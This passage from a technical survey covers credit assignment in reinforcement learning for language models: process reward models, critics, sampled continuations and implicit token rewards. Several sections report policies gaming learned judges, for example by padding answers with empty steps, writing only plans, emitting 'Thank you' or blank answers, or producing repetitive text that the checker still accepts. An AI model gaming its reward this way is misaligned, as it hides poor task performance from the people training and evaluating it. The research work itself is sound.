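Using the policy itself as the prover adds no new information about which steps are good. In that case, $Q^\pi + \alpha A^\pi$ equals $(1+\alpha)A^\pi + V^\pi$, and $V^\pi$ depends only on the prefix, so it acts as a baseline. The expected update is therefore the outcome-reward update multiplied by $1+\alpha$.

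A prover that is much too strong fails for another reason, because it solves the problem after any step, so no step changes its chance of success. Setlur and colleagues explore this with provers that take $K$ attempts and keep the best. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$ after a step, this prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Suppose the policy has a 10% chance of success after one step and a 20% chance after another. The gap between the two steps is 0.10 with one attempt, 0.25 with four (34% against 59%), and 0.03 with 32 (97% against nearly 100%). A very weak prover rarely solves the problem after any step, which also hides the difference between steps.

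The prover's ranking of which steps help must also roughly match the policy's, because progress is a form of one-step credit, in which errors in the estimates don't cancel out. The paper's theorem guarantees a larger improvement when the prover distinguishes more sharply between the policy's steps, and a smaller one when its ranking conflicts with the policy's.

Setlur and colleagues trained judges to predict progress and used them on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Accuracy was more than 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone, and training needed about a sixth as many samples. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both sizes, although the policies surpassed it within a few updates. The method also kept the answers more varied. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the smaller model solved fewer problems after training on outcome rewards than it had before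 reinforcement learning, but more after training on progress. When the reward was a strong prover's chance of success, rather than the change in that chance, the policy learned only to rephrase the question.

Progress can serve as a training label too. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) labels a step by comparing its success rate with that of the prefix before it. People reviewed 450 of these labels and corrected 46, or about 10%. They saw the proposed label first, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

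### Adding scores and taking the minimum

When a judge is used to choose among answers, it only has to cope with mistakes that occur naturally, because the model that wrote the answers was not trained on the judge's scores. When the scores are used for training, each update pushes the policy towards outputs that the judge wrongly scores too high. A weak judge can do badly even at selection. Wang and colleagues found that 7-billion-parameter judges became less accurate as they chose from more candidates, while 70-billion-parameter judges improved.

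The padding that Gao and colleagues observed, with its strings of one-word steps, fits the way they made their labels. Their judge learned from hard labels with eight continuations, and an empty step after a promising prefix still leads to the right answer. Such labels give the judge little reason to score an empty step low. Rescaling the scores to a standard range delayed the damage without preventing it: accuracy on MATH was 29.7% after two passes through the data and 12.4% after five. Clip, their cap on the scores, replaces each score $s_k$ with

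$$\min(s_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

for a threshold $\eta$. Good steps then earn nothing and poor ones cost something, so extra steps can never raise the total.

*Stop Summation* attributes the problem to adding up the step scores. Its judge, trained on PRM800K, scored a nine-step answer to a question about rotating a complex number. The first three steps set out a plan, and the other six carry it out but reach a wrong result. The table shows the credit each step gets, before subtracting any baseline, when training adds up all scores from that step on and when it uses the minimum score instead.

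| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, plan | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2, plan | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3, plan | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

The judge sensibly gives the wrong steps negative scores and the others positive scores. But summing these scores strongly encourages planning and discourages nearly every step after it, including steps 4 and 6, despite their high scores. A policy trained this way learned to write plans and stop before solving the problem.

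The minimum makes the worst step, $w$, determine the value of the answer. Steps up to and including $w$ get its score, and later steps get zero. Adding a step can't raise a minimum, so padding no longer pays, and the credit stays within the range of a single score however long the answer is. In practice *Stop Summation* uses a softened version, which multiplies each score by a weight before the usual addition:

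$$s_k^{*} = \frac{\exp(-s_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(-s_j/T)}\, s_k.$$

As $T$ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the worst step. The experiments used $T = 0.1$. With $T = 1$, the largest penalty in the example falls on step 5, the first wrong step.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 39.5% on five mathematics benchmarks before training. With sums, training collapsed at step 25 and the average fell to about 30% by step 80, even when outcome rewards were included. With the minimum and no outcome rewards, the average rose to 49.3%. With outcome rewards alone, it rose to 48.3%, and training took about three times as many steps as with the minimum to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks.

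However, the minimum also gives the policy an incentive to write fewer steps, since each step is another chance of a low score. From about training step 270, the policy began to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The judge reads from left to right and scores each step without access to any later text, so it rated these openings highly. This happened in every run that relied on the judge alone.

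Taking the minimum also penalises answers that correct their own mistakes. The second answer to 17 × 24 contained a slip, "64", but corrected it and reached 408. If the judge marks the slip as an error, the whole answer gets a low value even though its result is right. This is a drawback for models that reason at length and often revise their work.

### DeepSeek-R1's objections and the replies

*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for dropping process reward models after trying them early in the project. First, a step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and manual ones don't scale. Third, a learned judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes further resources. The paper adds that the failed attempt does not prove that the approach can't work.

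Steps are easiest to define when the task supplies them. *The Imitation Game* builds its problems from code, so each has a reference solution with known intermediate results. A small general-purpose model, Qwen3-4B, compares the policy's answer with these results to judge how far along the reference solution it got. The tasks extend well beyond mathematics, and judges trained only on mathematical steps have limited use there. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) attaches a list of criteria to each problem, divided into suggestions, pitfalls and bonuses. It combines the verdicts on each step with the correctness of the final answer to give separate advantages to individual tokens. Both methods need extra material for every problem, so some of the labelling is done on the problems instead of the answers.

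Judges have become much better at finding errors since DeepSeek-R1. The ProcessBench benchmark tests whether a judge can locate the first mistake in an answer. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and flawless answers. The judge in *Stop Summation* scored 57.5 in April 2025, slightly above the previous best that paper cites. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reached 85.2 with a 4-billion-parameter model trained without step labels. The model reasons about an answer, labels each step and predicts whether the final result is right. Training rewards only that prediction, but checking the steps carefully makes it more accurate, so the step labels improve too. Uesato and colleagues had found a similar effect four years earlier in their outcome-trained judge.

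Mathematical errors are relatively easy to judge, though. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a judge for models that search for documents before answering, using labels from a 32-billion-parameter language model. Human reviewers agreed with 84% of the labels on 50 rollouts. Agreement with stronger language models varied by type of step. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the sample, but judging them meant deciding whether a passage added useful new information, which is close to what a dense reward most needs to measure. Zhang treats all such judges as proxies for credit unless someone calibrates them against continuations or interventions that change the step.

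General language models don't remove the risk of exploitation either. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, an early version of the reward measured how many of the points in a human critique also appeared in the model's. The model learned to produce far too many points, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark results.

Most replies to the hacking objection limit how much reward a judge can add. Clip, Delta and the minimum bound the total. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the judge's scores so that they give wrong answers no bonus on average, although a well-reasoned wrong answer can still score higher than a careless one. Mixing in verified outcomes rewards the policy for finishing the problem. When *Stop Summation* supplied known answers for a tenth of the training problems, training stayed stable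 and the policy did not end up producing mostly empty answers.

Verifying outcomes does not prevent every failure. In another *Stop Summation* run, with the weight on step scores doubled, the policy began to produce long, repetitive answers that the checker still marked as correct. Training collapsed within five updates. The judge did not catch the repetition because its training data contained none. Giving zero reward to answers flagged by a repetition detector helped little, since the policy learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

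### Comparisons with outcome-only training

A judge is useful only if training with it works better than training with the checker alone. *ProcessThinker* (2026) tests this on models that reason about images and video as well as text. Its step reward is the fraction of continuations from each prefix that succeed, averaged over the answer. The table shows its results alongside those from Gao and colleagues and *Stop Summation*, all as percent accuracy.

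| Comparison | Outcome rewards only | Step scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, MATH, 1.5 billion parameters | 30.6 | not reported | 31.4 |
| *Stop Summation*, five mathematics benchmarks, 7 billion parameters | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| *ProcessThinker*, four benchmarks | 57.6 | 59.7 | 57.9 |

In *Stop Summation*, the five-point gain from mixing step and outcome rewards comes mostly from one small benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four benchmarks, average accuracy was 46.0% with both rewards and 45.3% with outcome rewards only. Two other starting models gained 3.8 and 2.7 points from mixing, and those gains did not depend on AMC23. All these figures come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show the later collapse of runs that used the judge alone. Gao and colleagues found a gain of less than one point, but it recurred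 on nearly every model and measure they tried.

*ProcessThinker* reports a clearer advantage for step scores, at 2.2 points, but its reward comes from fresh continuations instead of a trained judge. The result therefore supports feedback on steps more than process reward models. Adding the outcome reward removed most of the gain, the opposite of the pattern in *Stop Summation*. The *ProcessThinker* runs share the same preparation and training algorithm, which makes the comparison fair, but better tuning of the outcome-only run could plausibly close a gap of this size. *Stop Summation* reports a larger effect, a saving in training steps, but doesn't count the resources needed to build and run the judge.

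## Rewards from the estimated chance of success

A process reward model scores the text of a step. Other methods estimate how much the step changed the policy's chance of reaching a correct answer and use that change as the step's credit.

With rewards of 0 and 1, this chance is the value function $V$, and the advantage of a token is simply

$$A(s_t, y_t) = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

and the last token gets the final reward minus the value of the prefix before it. Over a whole answer these credits add up to $R - V(s_0)$. This is one-step credit with the policy's own value function as the potential. An algorithm has to estimate the values, either with a trained critic or by sampling.

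### Generalised advantage estimation

When a critic learns from a 10,000-token answer, all 10,000 of its predictions have the same target, 0 or 1. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, introduced the usual way to turn these predictions into advantages. Writing $\hat V$ for the critic's estimate and $r_t$ for the reward at token $t$, the formula is

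$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

The discount $\gamma$ is usually 1 for text. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much the credit depends on later events. At $\lambda = 0$, a token gets only the change in value that it caused. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate values cancel and leave $R - \hat V(s_t)$, the final reward minus a baseline. The table applies three settings to the fourth answer to 17 × 24, treating each step as one action and using the same values as before (0.5, 0.8 and 0.3).

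| Step | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 24 = 480 | +0.3 | −0.025 | −0.5 |
| minus 62 | −0.5 | −0.65 | −0.8 |
| is 418 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Lowering $\lambda$ reduces variance but adds bias wherever the critic is wrong. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the worse problem because it remains even with unlimited samples and can make training settle on a poor policy.

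When actions are tokens, the estimate can rely heavily on the critic even when $\lambda$ is close to 1. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the average lookahead is about 100 tokens. For a token 1,000 places before the end, the final reward has a weight of $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004.

### Why critics did poorly

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) measured the accuracy of PPO's critic on competition mathematics. They took prefixes from a 7-billion-parameter model's answers, sampled 256 continuations from each, and treated the success rate as the prefix's true value. The share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of this value started low and rose to only 65% during training. In a second test, they sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic rated the best one highest. For most of training, it did little better than chance.

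This critic's predictions explained 70–90% of the variance in values, which makes it well trained by the standard measure of critic quality. It could have achieved this mostly by separating easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between two next steps. Its errors also grew towards the end of an answer. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that early steps resemble the training data closely enough for the critic to rely on memory, while later steps are more varied. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) add in *Segment Policy Optimization* that each prompt is in effect a separate environment, and the critic may see only eight answers from each.

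### A critic that sees other answers

To predict success from a prefix, a critic needs to estimate both the right answer and how the policy is likely to continue. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about both by putting other answers to the same question, with their rewards, in the critic's context. The policy is never given this extra context, so it doesn't need it after training.

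The critic's context must leave out the answer under evaluation and its reward. Otherwise the critic can copy the reward, and every advantage $R - \hat V$ becomes zero. A critic trained with this leak reached zero training loss, and its values did not correlate with those of the proper in-context critic.

Manvi and colleagues generated 32 answers to each training problem with Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and trained a critic, built on the same model, that sees other attempts at the problem. They tested it at nine points in each of 16 answers, using eight continuations per point to estimate the true value. Its squared error was 0.08 in the first third of the answers, 0.12 in the middle third and 0.02 in the last, compared with 0.17, 0.29 and 0.05 for an ordinary critic. Always guessing 0.5 can't give a squared error above 0.25, so the ordinary critic was worse than a constant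 guess in the middle, where credit matters most. Showing the critic the correct answer instead of other attempts helped less. Showing it more attempts kept helping, but slowly. According to the fitted curve, doubling their number reduces the prediction loss by about 10%.

For policy training they used 1,024 answers, one per problem, and kept the critic fixed. The table shows accuracy in percent.

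| Method | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5 | 72.4 | 45.6 | 80.9 |
| GRPO | 19.0 | 79.6 | 58.1 | 85.0 |
| PPO, ordinary critic, $\lambda = 0.99$ | 17.3 | 78.9 | 55.1 | 83.8 |
| PPO, in-context critic, $\lambda = 0.99$ | 16.6 | 79.8 | 57.4 | 83.5 |
| PPO, ordinary critic, $\lambda = 0$ | 11.5 | 71.5 | 47.8 | 80.4 |
| PPO, in-context critic, $\lambda = 0$ | 29.3 | 84.7 | 70.3 | 86.9 |

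With $\lambda = 0$, training with the ordinary critic brought almost no improvement, while training with the in-context critic gave the best result on every benchmark. The comparison with GRPO is uneven because the in-context critic had also learned from a large set of earlier answers. Ordinary PPO is the fairer comparison because its critic learned from the same set.

It is less clear why the better critic made so little difference at $\lambda = 0.99$. Manvi and colleagues say that this setting relies mainly on actual outcomes, but the model's answers could run to 32,000 tokens, and even in an answer of a few thousand, most tokens would still get their credit from the critic. The experiments cover only one small model, mathematics, and a single short round of training, so they don't show whether the critic stays accurate as the policy changes.

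### VinePPO: asking the policy itself

The other way to estimate a value is to sample continuations, as Math-Shepherd did to label steps, but from the current policy and during training. This needs no critic. The algorithm of Kazemnejad and colleagues works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight answers to each question, as in ordinary PPO.
2. The system splits each answer into steps, mainly at line breaks and punctuation.
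3. At every boundary between steps, it feeds the prefix back to the current policy and samples $K$ continuations, with $K = 9$ by default.
4. The checker marks the continuations, and the share of right answers becomes the value of that prefix.
5. Every token in a step gets the value after the step minus the value before it.
6. PPO updates the policy on the original answers. The continuations serve only to estimate values.

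Many of the resulting credits are zero. In one answer about the vertex of a parabola, the two steps that completed the square got +0.2 and +0.5, while the other six got 0.

VinePPO had higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and three other methods on both GSM8K and MATH, with both a 1.1-billion and a 7-billion-parameter model. The margin was wider on MATH, the harder benchmark, where PPO reached 42.8% with the larger model. On MATH, VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy after 2.8 times fewer updates with the larger model and nine times fewer with the smaller one, although each update took longer. Accuracy also rose as $K$ increased from 1 to 3 to 9.

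Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the gain to more accurate values, but VinePPO also assigns credit differently from their PPO runs. Those runs used $\lambda = 1$, the best setting they found between 0.95 and 1, so the critic was only a baseline. VinePPO uses one-step credit, which also removes the randomness of everything after the step. The experiment therefore shows that accurate one-step credit beats outcome rewards with a mediocre baseline, but not how much each change contributes to the gain.

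### Sampling error with eight continuations

Suppose the system samples eight continuations after "20 × 24 = 480" and eight more after the next step, "minus 62". Six of the first eight and three of the second eight reach the correct answer, 408. The estimated chances of success are 0.75 and 0.375, so the mistaken step "minus 62" gets a reward of −0.375. The true chances are 0.8 and 0.3, which would have given a reward of −0.5.

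For true values $p$ before the step and $q$ after it, the variance of the estimated credit is

$$\frac{p(1-p) + q(1-q)}{K} = \frac{0.16 + 0.21}{8} \approx 0.046,$$

which makes the standard error about 0.22. That is good enough for a blunder this large: the estimate fails to come out negative less than 3% of the time. Smaller effects are harder to detect. A step that raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6 gets a negative credit about 25% of the time. The filler step "480 is an even number", which leaves the chance at 0.8, typically gets about 0.2 in one direction or the other. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations.

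The errors in neighbouring steps' credits are linked, because the estimated value between two steps enters both credits with opposite signs. If that estimate is too low, the first step looks harmful and the next looks helpful. One answer that Kazemnejad and colleagues include has this pattern, with credits of −0.3 and +0.4 for two routine steps in adding fractions. They note that neither step is meaningfully wrong or insightful, and sampling error could account for both numbers.

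Errors in estimating the chance of success from sampled continuations average out over many answers, unlike a critic's mistakes. They are smallest when success or failure is nearly certain. With nine continuations, an estimate near 0.5 is typically off by 0.17, yet VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70–90% of the time. Most of the prefixes must therefore have been almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail.

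### Segments and trees

Estimating the value where it hasn't changed wastes continuations, so Guo and colleagues don't require segment boundaries to match the steps of an argument. In their chain method, a segment ends once it contains a fixed number of tokens to which the policy gave a low probability, since the answer could easily have continued differently at those tokens. By default, every token in a segment shares its credit, but they also tried giving the credit only to the low-probability tokens.

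The tree method reuses samples. The policy writes several first segments, continues each in several ways, and repeats this until the answers are complete. A node's value is the average reward of the finished answers below it. For example, a tree that splits in two at each of three levels ends in eight answers. If three of the four answers under the left branch are correct and one of the four under the right branch is, the branches' values are 0.75 and 0.25, and the root's value is 0.5. The left branch therefore gets +0.25 and the right −0.25. Each finished answer contributes to the value of every node above it, so a tree takes less compute than separate continuations. But values near the bottom average very few answers, only two in this example.

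Guo and colleagues report that the chain method was 6 to 12 percentage points more accurate than PPO and GRPO on GSM8K, and that the tree method was 7 to 11 points more accurate than GRPO on MATH-500. They measured the MATH-500 gain with limits of 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, which are tight for a model that reasons at length, so some of that gain may come from shorter answers.

### Turns as single actions

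For agents, the turn is often the natural unit of credit. The credit for a turn is still the change in value, but the value after the turn also depends on the environment's reply. A well-chosen search that happens to time out therefore gets negative credit. The effect of chance averages out over many runs, but it adds variance.

Zhang describes several ways to estimate values between turns. AgentPRM trains a critic with generalised advantage estimation, because rerunning an environment for every continuation takes a lot of compute. ArCHer trains a critic on turns and uses its values as rewards when updating the tokens inside each turn. SWEET-RL gives its critic the reference answer, which the agent doesn't see. Turn-PPO also changes the update, using one advantage and one importance ratio for each turn.

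GiGPO finds environment states that several runs of the same task reached, and compares the results of the different actions they took there, so it needs neither a critic nor continuations. This works in a simulated house, where many runs pass through the same room, but is impossible for a written answer, where a prefix doesn't recur. IGPO credits a turn with the change in the logarithm of the chance of success. A turn that raises the chance from 1% to 2% therefore gets the same credit as one that raises it from 40% to 80%, which favours early progress on hard tasks.

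### Choosing where to check

Sampling continuations at every turn of a long run takes a lot of compute, and most turns don't affect the outcome. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use a language model to choose one segment to check. Their method, ProVer, applies to groups of eight runs in which one, two or three succeeded. The language model reads the shortest successful run, searches the failed runs for a recurring mistake, and picks a segment of at most four turns in which the successful run avoided it. ProVer then restores the environment to its state just before the segment and samples eight continuations with the current policy, and does the same from the state just after the segment. If the success rate is higher after the segment, ProVer adds the difference to the GRPO advantage of the segment's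 tokens; otherwise it leaves the advantage unchanged.

The tests used a text-based household simulator (ALFWorld), a simulated online shop (WebShop) and question answering with a search tool (SearchQA). The table gives success rates in percent for Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters.

| Model and method | ALFWorld | WebShop | SearchQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, GRPO | 84.1 | 42.5 | 35.6 | 54.1 |
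| 2B, GRPO with extra runs | 84.1 | 39.0 | 37.8 | 53.6 |
| 2B, ProVer | 90.8 | 47.7 | 39.8 | 59.4 |
| 4B, GRPO | 93.8 | 45.7 | 40.9 | 60.1 |
| 4B, GRPO with extra runs | 93.3 | 44.9 | 41.2 | 59.8 |
| 4B, ProVer, random segments | 94.0 | 42.4 | 42.8 | 59.7 |
| 4B, ProVer | 98.3 | 47.9 | 47.0 | 64.4 |

The second and fifth rows add as many runs as ProVer samples continuations, so more data alone doesn't explain the gains. Random segments went through the same check, but the average was no better than with plain GRPO, so the choice of segment matters a lot. On SearchQA, 62.5% of the judge's proposals raised the measured success rate, compared with 19.5% of random ones. With the same judge model, CriticSearch, which uses the judge's verdicts directly as credit, averaged 54.3% and 62.3% for the two model sizes.

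The margins of error are wider than the table suggests. The larger model's gain on ALFWorld is six more games out of 134. Jung and colleagues repeated the evaluation three times but don't report repeated training runs. SearchQA accuracy was 43.8% with a stronger judge from the same family, instead of 47.0%, but the difference may be variation between runs.

Keeping only positive differences also adds a bias, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge. If the chance of success is 0.5 both before and after a segment, the average bonus should be zero, but discarding the negative estimates makes it about 0.1. ProVer checks only successful runs, so it never locates the mistake in a failed one.

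A task's checker can sometimes supply credit without any continuations. *VICT* (2026) uses facts that the checker exposes during a run and reports gains over GRPO of 16.1 points on ALFWorld and 17.5 on WebShop with a 7-billion-parameter model. Its GRPO baseline on ALFWorld was 77.6%, compared with 93.8% for the newer 4-billion-parameter model in the table, so the gains in the two papers are not comparable.

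### Restoring the state of an environment

Every method that samples continuations has to return to an earlier point. Zhang distinguishes three ways of doing so. The simplest is to feed the text back to the model, as VinePPO does. A stricter way is to resume the exact state of the inference engine, including its cached calculations and random number generator, since recomputing a prefix can give slightly different probabilities. These two ways restore nothing outside the model. If an agent has deleted a file or placed an order, feeding back the transcript up to the previous turn does not undo it, and the continuations start from the wrong state.

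Jung and colleagues could restore exact states because they worked with simulators and a fixed copy of Wikipedia, but a live website can't be restored this way. Some methods instead use a language model to predict how the run would have gone with a different action. Zhang treats these predictions as estimates relative to that model, which need calibration against real reruns before anyone interprets them as causal effects. Even a perfect rerun measures an action's credit only relative to a chosen alternative action and a chosen policy for the rest of the run.

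Zhang also argues that without restored states, transcripts may not show whether an action helped or harmed. Suppose a server has a hidden setting that is on half the time and doesn't appear in the transcript. The agent uses command A whenever the setting is on and command B whenever it is off, and every run succeeds. A might always work while B fails when the setting is on, which would make A's average success rate 0.5 higher than B's. Or B might always work while A fails when the setting is off, which would make A's rate 0.5 lower. Both possibilities produce the same transcripts and rewards, so no method that uses only those can tell which is true.

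The proof depends on a hidden fact that influences both the agent's choice and the result. This happens when a log omits something the agent saw, such as a screenshot or the end of a long tool reply, or when the runs come from people. It is less of a problem in ordinary training, where the policy sees only the recorded text and its action is sampled at random. The hidden fact then can't affect the choice, and comparing enough runs with the same history would show which action works better on average. In practice, long histories almost never repeat, so a system that can't restore the environment has to rely on a critic to generalise from similar ones.

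## Rewards from token probabilities

Continuations require extra generation, and judges and critics need their own training. Other methods assign credit to every token using models that a training run already has, usually by comparing the probabilities two models give it. These rewards are dense and easy to obtain, but a token's probability is only indirectly related to whether the token helps.

### A reward model made of two language models

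Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train a reward model only on whether whole answers are right. An ordinary reward model has an extra layer that outputs a score. Theirs is a language model $\pi_\phi$, and its score for an answer is a scaled log-ratio,

$$r_\phi(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model and $\beta$ is 0.05. Training pushes this score up for right answers and down for wrong ones. Like the KL penalty, the score splits into one term per token:

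$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

A token's *implicit reward* is the natural log of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a fixed coefficient, here 0.05. In the faulty answer to 17 × 24, suppose the reference model gives the wrong number "62" a probability of 0.20 and the trained model gives it 0.05. The token's reward is 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.20), or about −0.07. If training raised the probability of the correct "72" from 0.30 to 0.60, that token's reward would be about +0.03.

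Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total of these rewards is an average over possible endings:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\left[e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}\right].$$

This holds because the exponential inside the brackets is the trained model's probability for a complete answer divided by the reference model's. The trained model's probabilities for all the ways to finish a prefix add up to its probability for the prefix, so averaging this ratio over the reference model's continuations gives the ratio for the prefix itself. For a fixed reward, a large $\beta$ brings the formula's value close to the average reward over continuations, which Math-Shepherd's soft labels estimate. A small $\beta$ brings it close to the reward of the best continuation, which the hard labels estimate.

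An ideal case shows what the token rewards could mean. Imagine a trained model that writes exactly what the reference model would write, but with all the wrong answers removed. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a token is then the chance of success after the token divided by the chance before it, so

$$r_t = \beta\,\big[\log V(s_{t+1}) - \log V(s_t)\big],$$

where $V$ is the reference model's chance of success. In the running example, the correct first step raised this chance from 0.5 to 0.8 and the slip lowered it to 0.3. Before scaling by $\beta$, the step would earn +0.47 and the slip −0.98. This is the credit that IGPO gives to an agent's turns, obtained here without sampling a continuation.

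Training in practice does not guarantee this. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that outcome labels constrain only the total for a finished answer. The identity above fixes the token rewards when the model's total is right for every possible continuation, but training covers only a few continuations. Many ways of dividing the credit among tokens fit those few equally well, including some that reward formatting that happens to accompany success.

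Their remedy trains the running total, divided by the number of tokens so far, to predict the final outcome at every prefix. A critic learns the same way, but here the prediction is still a log-ratio. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the remedy raised the F1 score on ProcessBench, which tests finding the first mistake, from 25.4 to 39.1. Accuracy in choosing among finished answers rose only from 26.3% to 28.1%. This difference supports their diagnosis, because ranking finished answers requires good totals but not a good division of credit. Yuan and colleagues tested their model only on choosing among answers, where it beat their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd. Adding step labels to its training brought no further gain.

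### PRIME

An implicit reward model needs no labels beyond the checker's verdicts, and reinforcement learning already produces those for every answer. The reward model can therefore keep learning as the policy changes. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, built a method called PRIME on this idea:

1. The policy, the reward model and the reference model all start as copies of one fine-tuned model. The token rewards therefore start at zero.
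2. The policy writes four answers to each of 256 prompts, and a checker marks them. The system drops prompts that are too easy or too hard.
3. The reward model assigns its token rewards, then trains on the checker's verdicts.
4. Each token's advantage is the sum of the token rewards from that point on plus the outcome reward, each measured against the other answers to the prompt.
5. The policy takes a PPO update.

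The table compares PRIME with the same training on outcome rewards alone, starting from a 7-billion-parameter model. It shows accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Before training | Outcome only, 240 steps | PRIME, 240 steps | PRIME, 592 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| AMC | 30.1 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 57.8 |
| MATH-500 | 66.2 | 73.2 | 78.2 | 79.2 |
| Minerva Math | 32.7 | 36.4 | 39.3 | 38.6 |
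| OlympiadBench | 29.8 | 35.4 | 40.3 | 42.1 |
| LeetCode | 21.7 | 28.3 | 31.1 | 33.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.8 | 26.7 | 27.5 | 28.6 |
| Average | 28.8 | 36.9 | 41.0 | 43.9 |

PRIME took 40% as many steps as the outcome-only run to reach the same training reward. It still led by 3.7% when both runs continued to 800 steps, and by about 4.4% when the policy generated 16 answers per prompt instead of four.

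Cui and colleagues also compared updated and frozen reward models. They first trained a reward model on 500,000 additional answers from other models. When they froze it, its accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones started high and fell steadily as the policy changed. When they kept updating it, its accuracy rose, and the policy did better too. The best results came from a reward model that started as a copy of the initial policy, without this extra training, possibly because it learned only from the policy's own answers. The accuracy measure uses the total reward for each answer, so the results show that updating keeps the totals reliable, but not whether it improves how the reward is divided among tokens.

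It is doubtful that the division among tokens produces PRIME's gain. Without discounting, the token rewards from a given token on sum to the answer's total minus the running total before that token, which acts only as a baseline, like the potential in shaping with full returns. On average, then, PRIME's update is that of the outcome reward plus a learned score for the whole answer. (PRIME also subtracts an average from every token's reward, which adds a term that depends on length.)

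One of the paper's own experiments fits this reading. Using the running totals only as a baseline for the outcome reward worked much worse than PRIME's default, and the two versions differ by exactly the whole-answer score. The expected value of that score, apart from the factor $\beta$, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_\phi),$$

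so it rewards the policy for moving away from the reference model and toward the reward model. This could speed up learning even if no single token reward were accurate.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the same log-ratio to agents, with one reward for each action. Its reward model is trained on pairs of runs at the same task, labeled only by which run did better. The latest policy serves as the reference.

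### Dividing one score among the tokens

Training on human preferences often starts with an ordinary reward model that scores the finished answer. Several methods divide this score among the tokens, either by examining the model's internals or by querying it repeatedly. They differ in what counts as evidence that a token caused the score.

In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) divide the reward model's score among the tokens in proportion to their attention weights, which determine how much a transformer draws on each token when it computes an output. They take the weights from the reward model's last layer as it computes the score. If the score is 2 and a token has 30% of the attention, the token gets 0.6. This assumes that the tokens the model draws on most are responsible for the score. In *SCAR*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues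 (2025) point out that much of the computation happens in earlier layers, and that attention weights are never negative. A mistake in an answer with a positive score therefore gets positive credit, and it gets more credit the more the reward model attends to it.

*RED* (2024) runs the reward model on every prefix and rewards each token with the change in score that it causes. The prefix score is a potential, so the rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. The method assumes that a reward model trained on complete answers can also score unfinished ones sensibly. Zhang, a co-author of SCAR, argues in a research proposal on dense rewards that these scores are often inaccurate because partial answers lie outside the model's training data.

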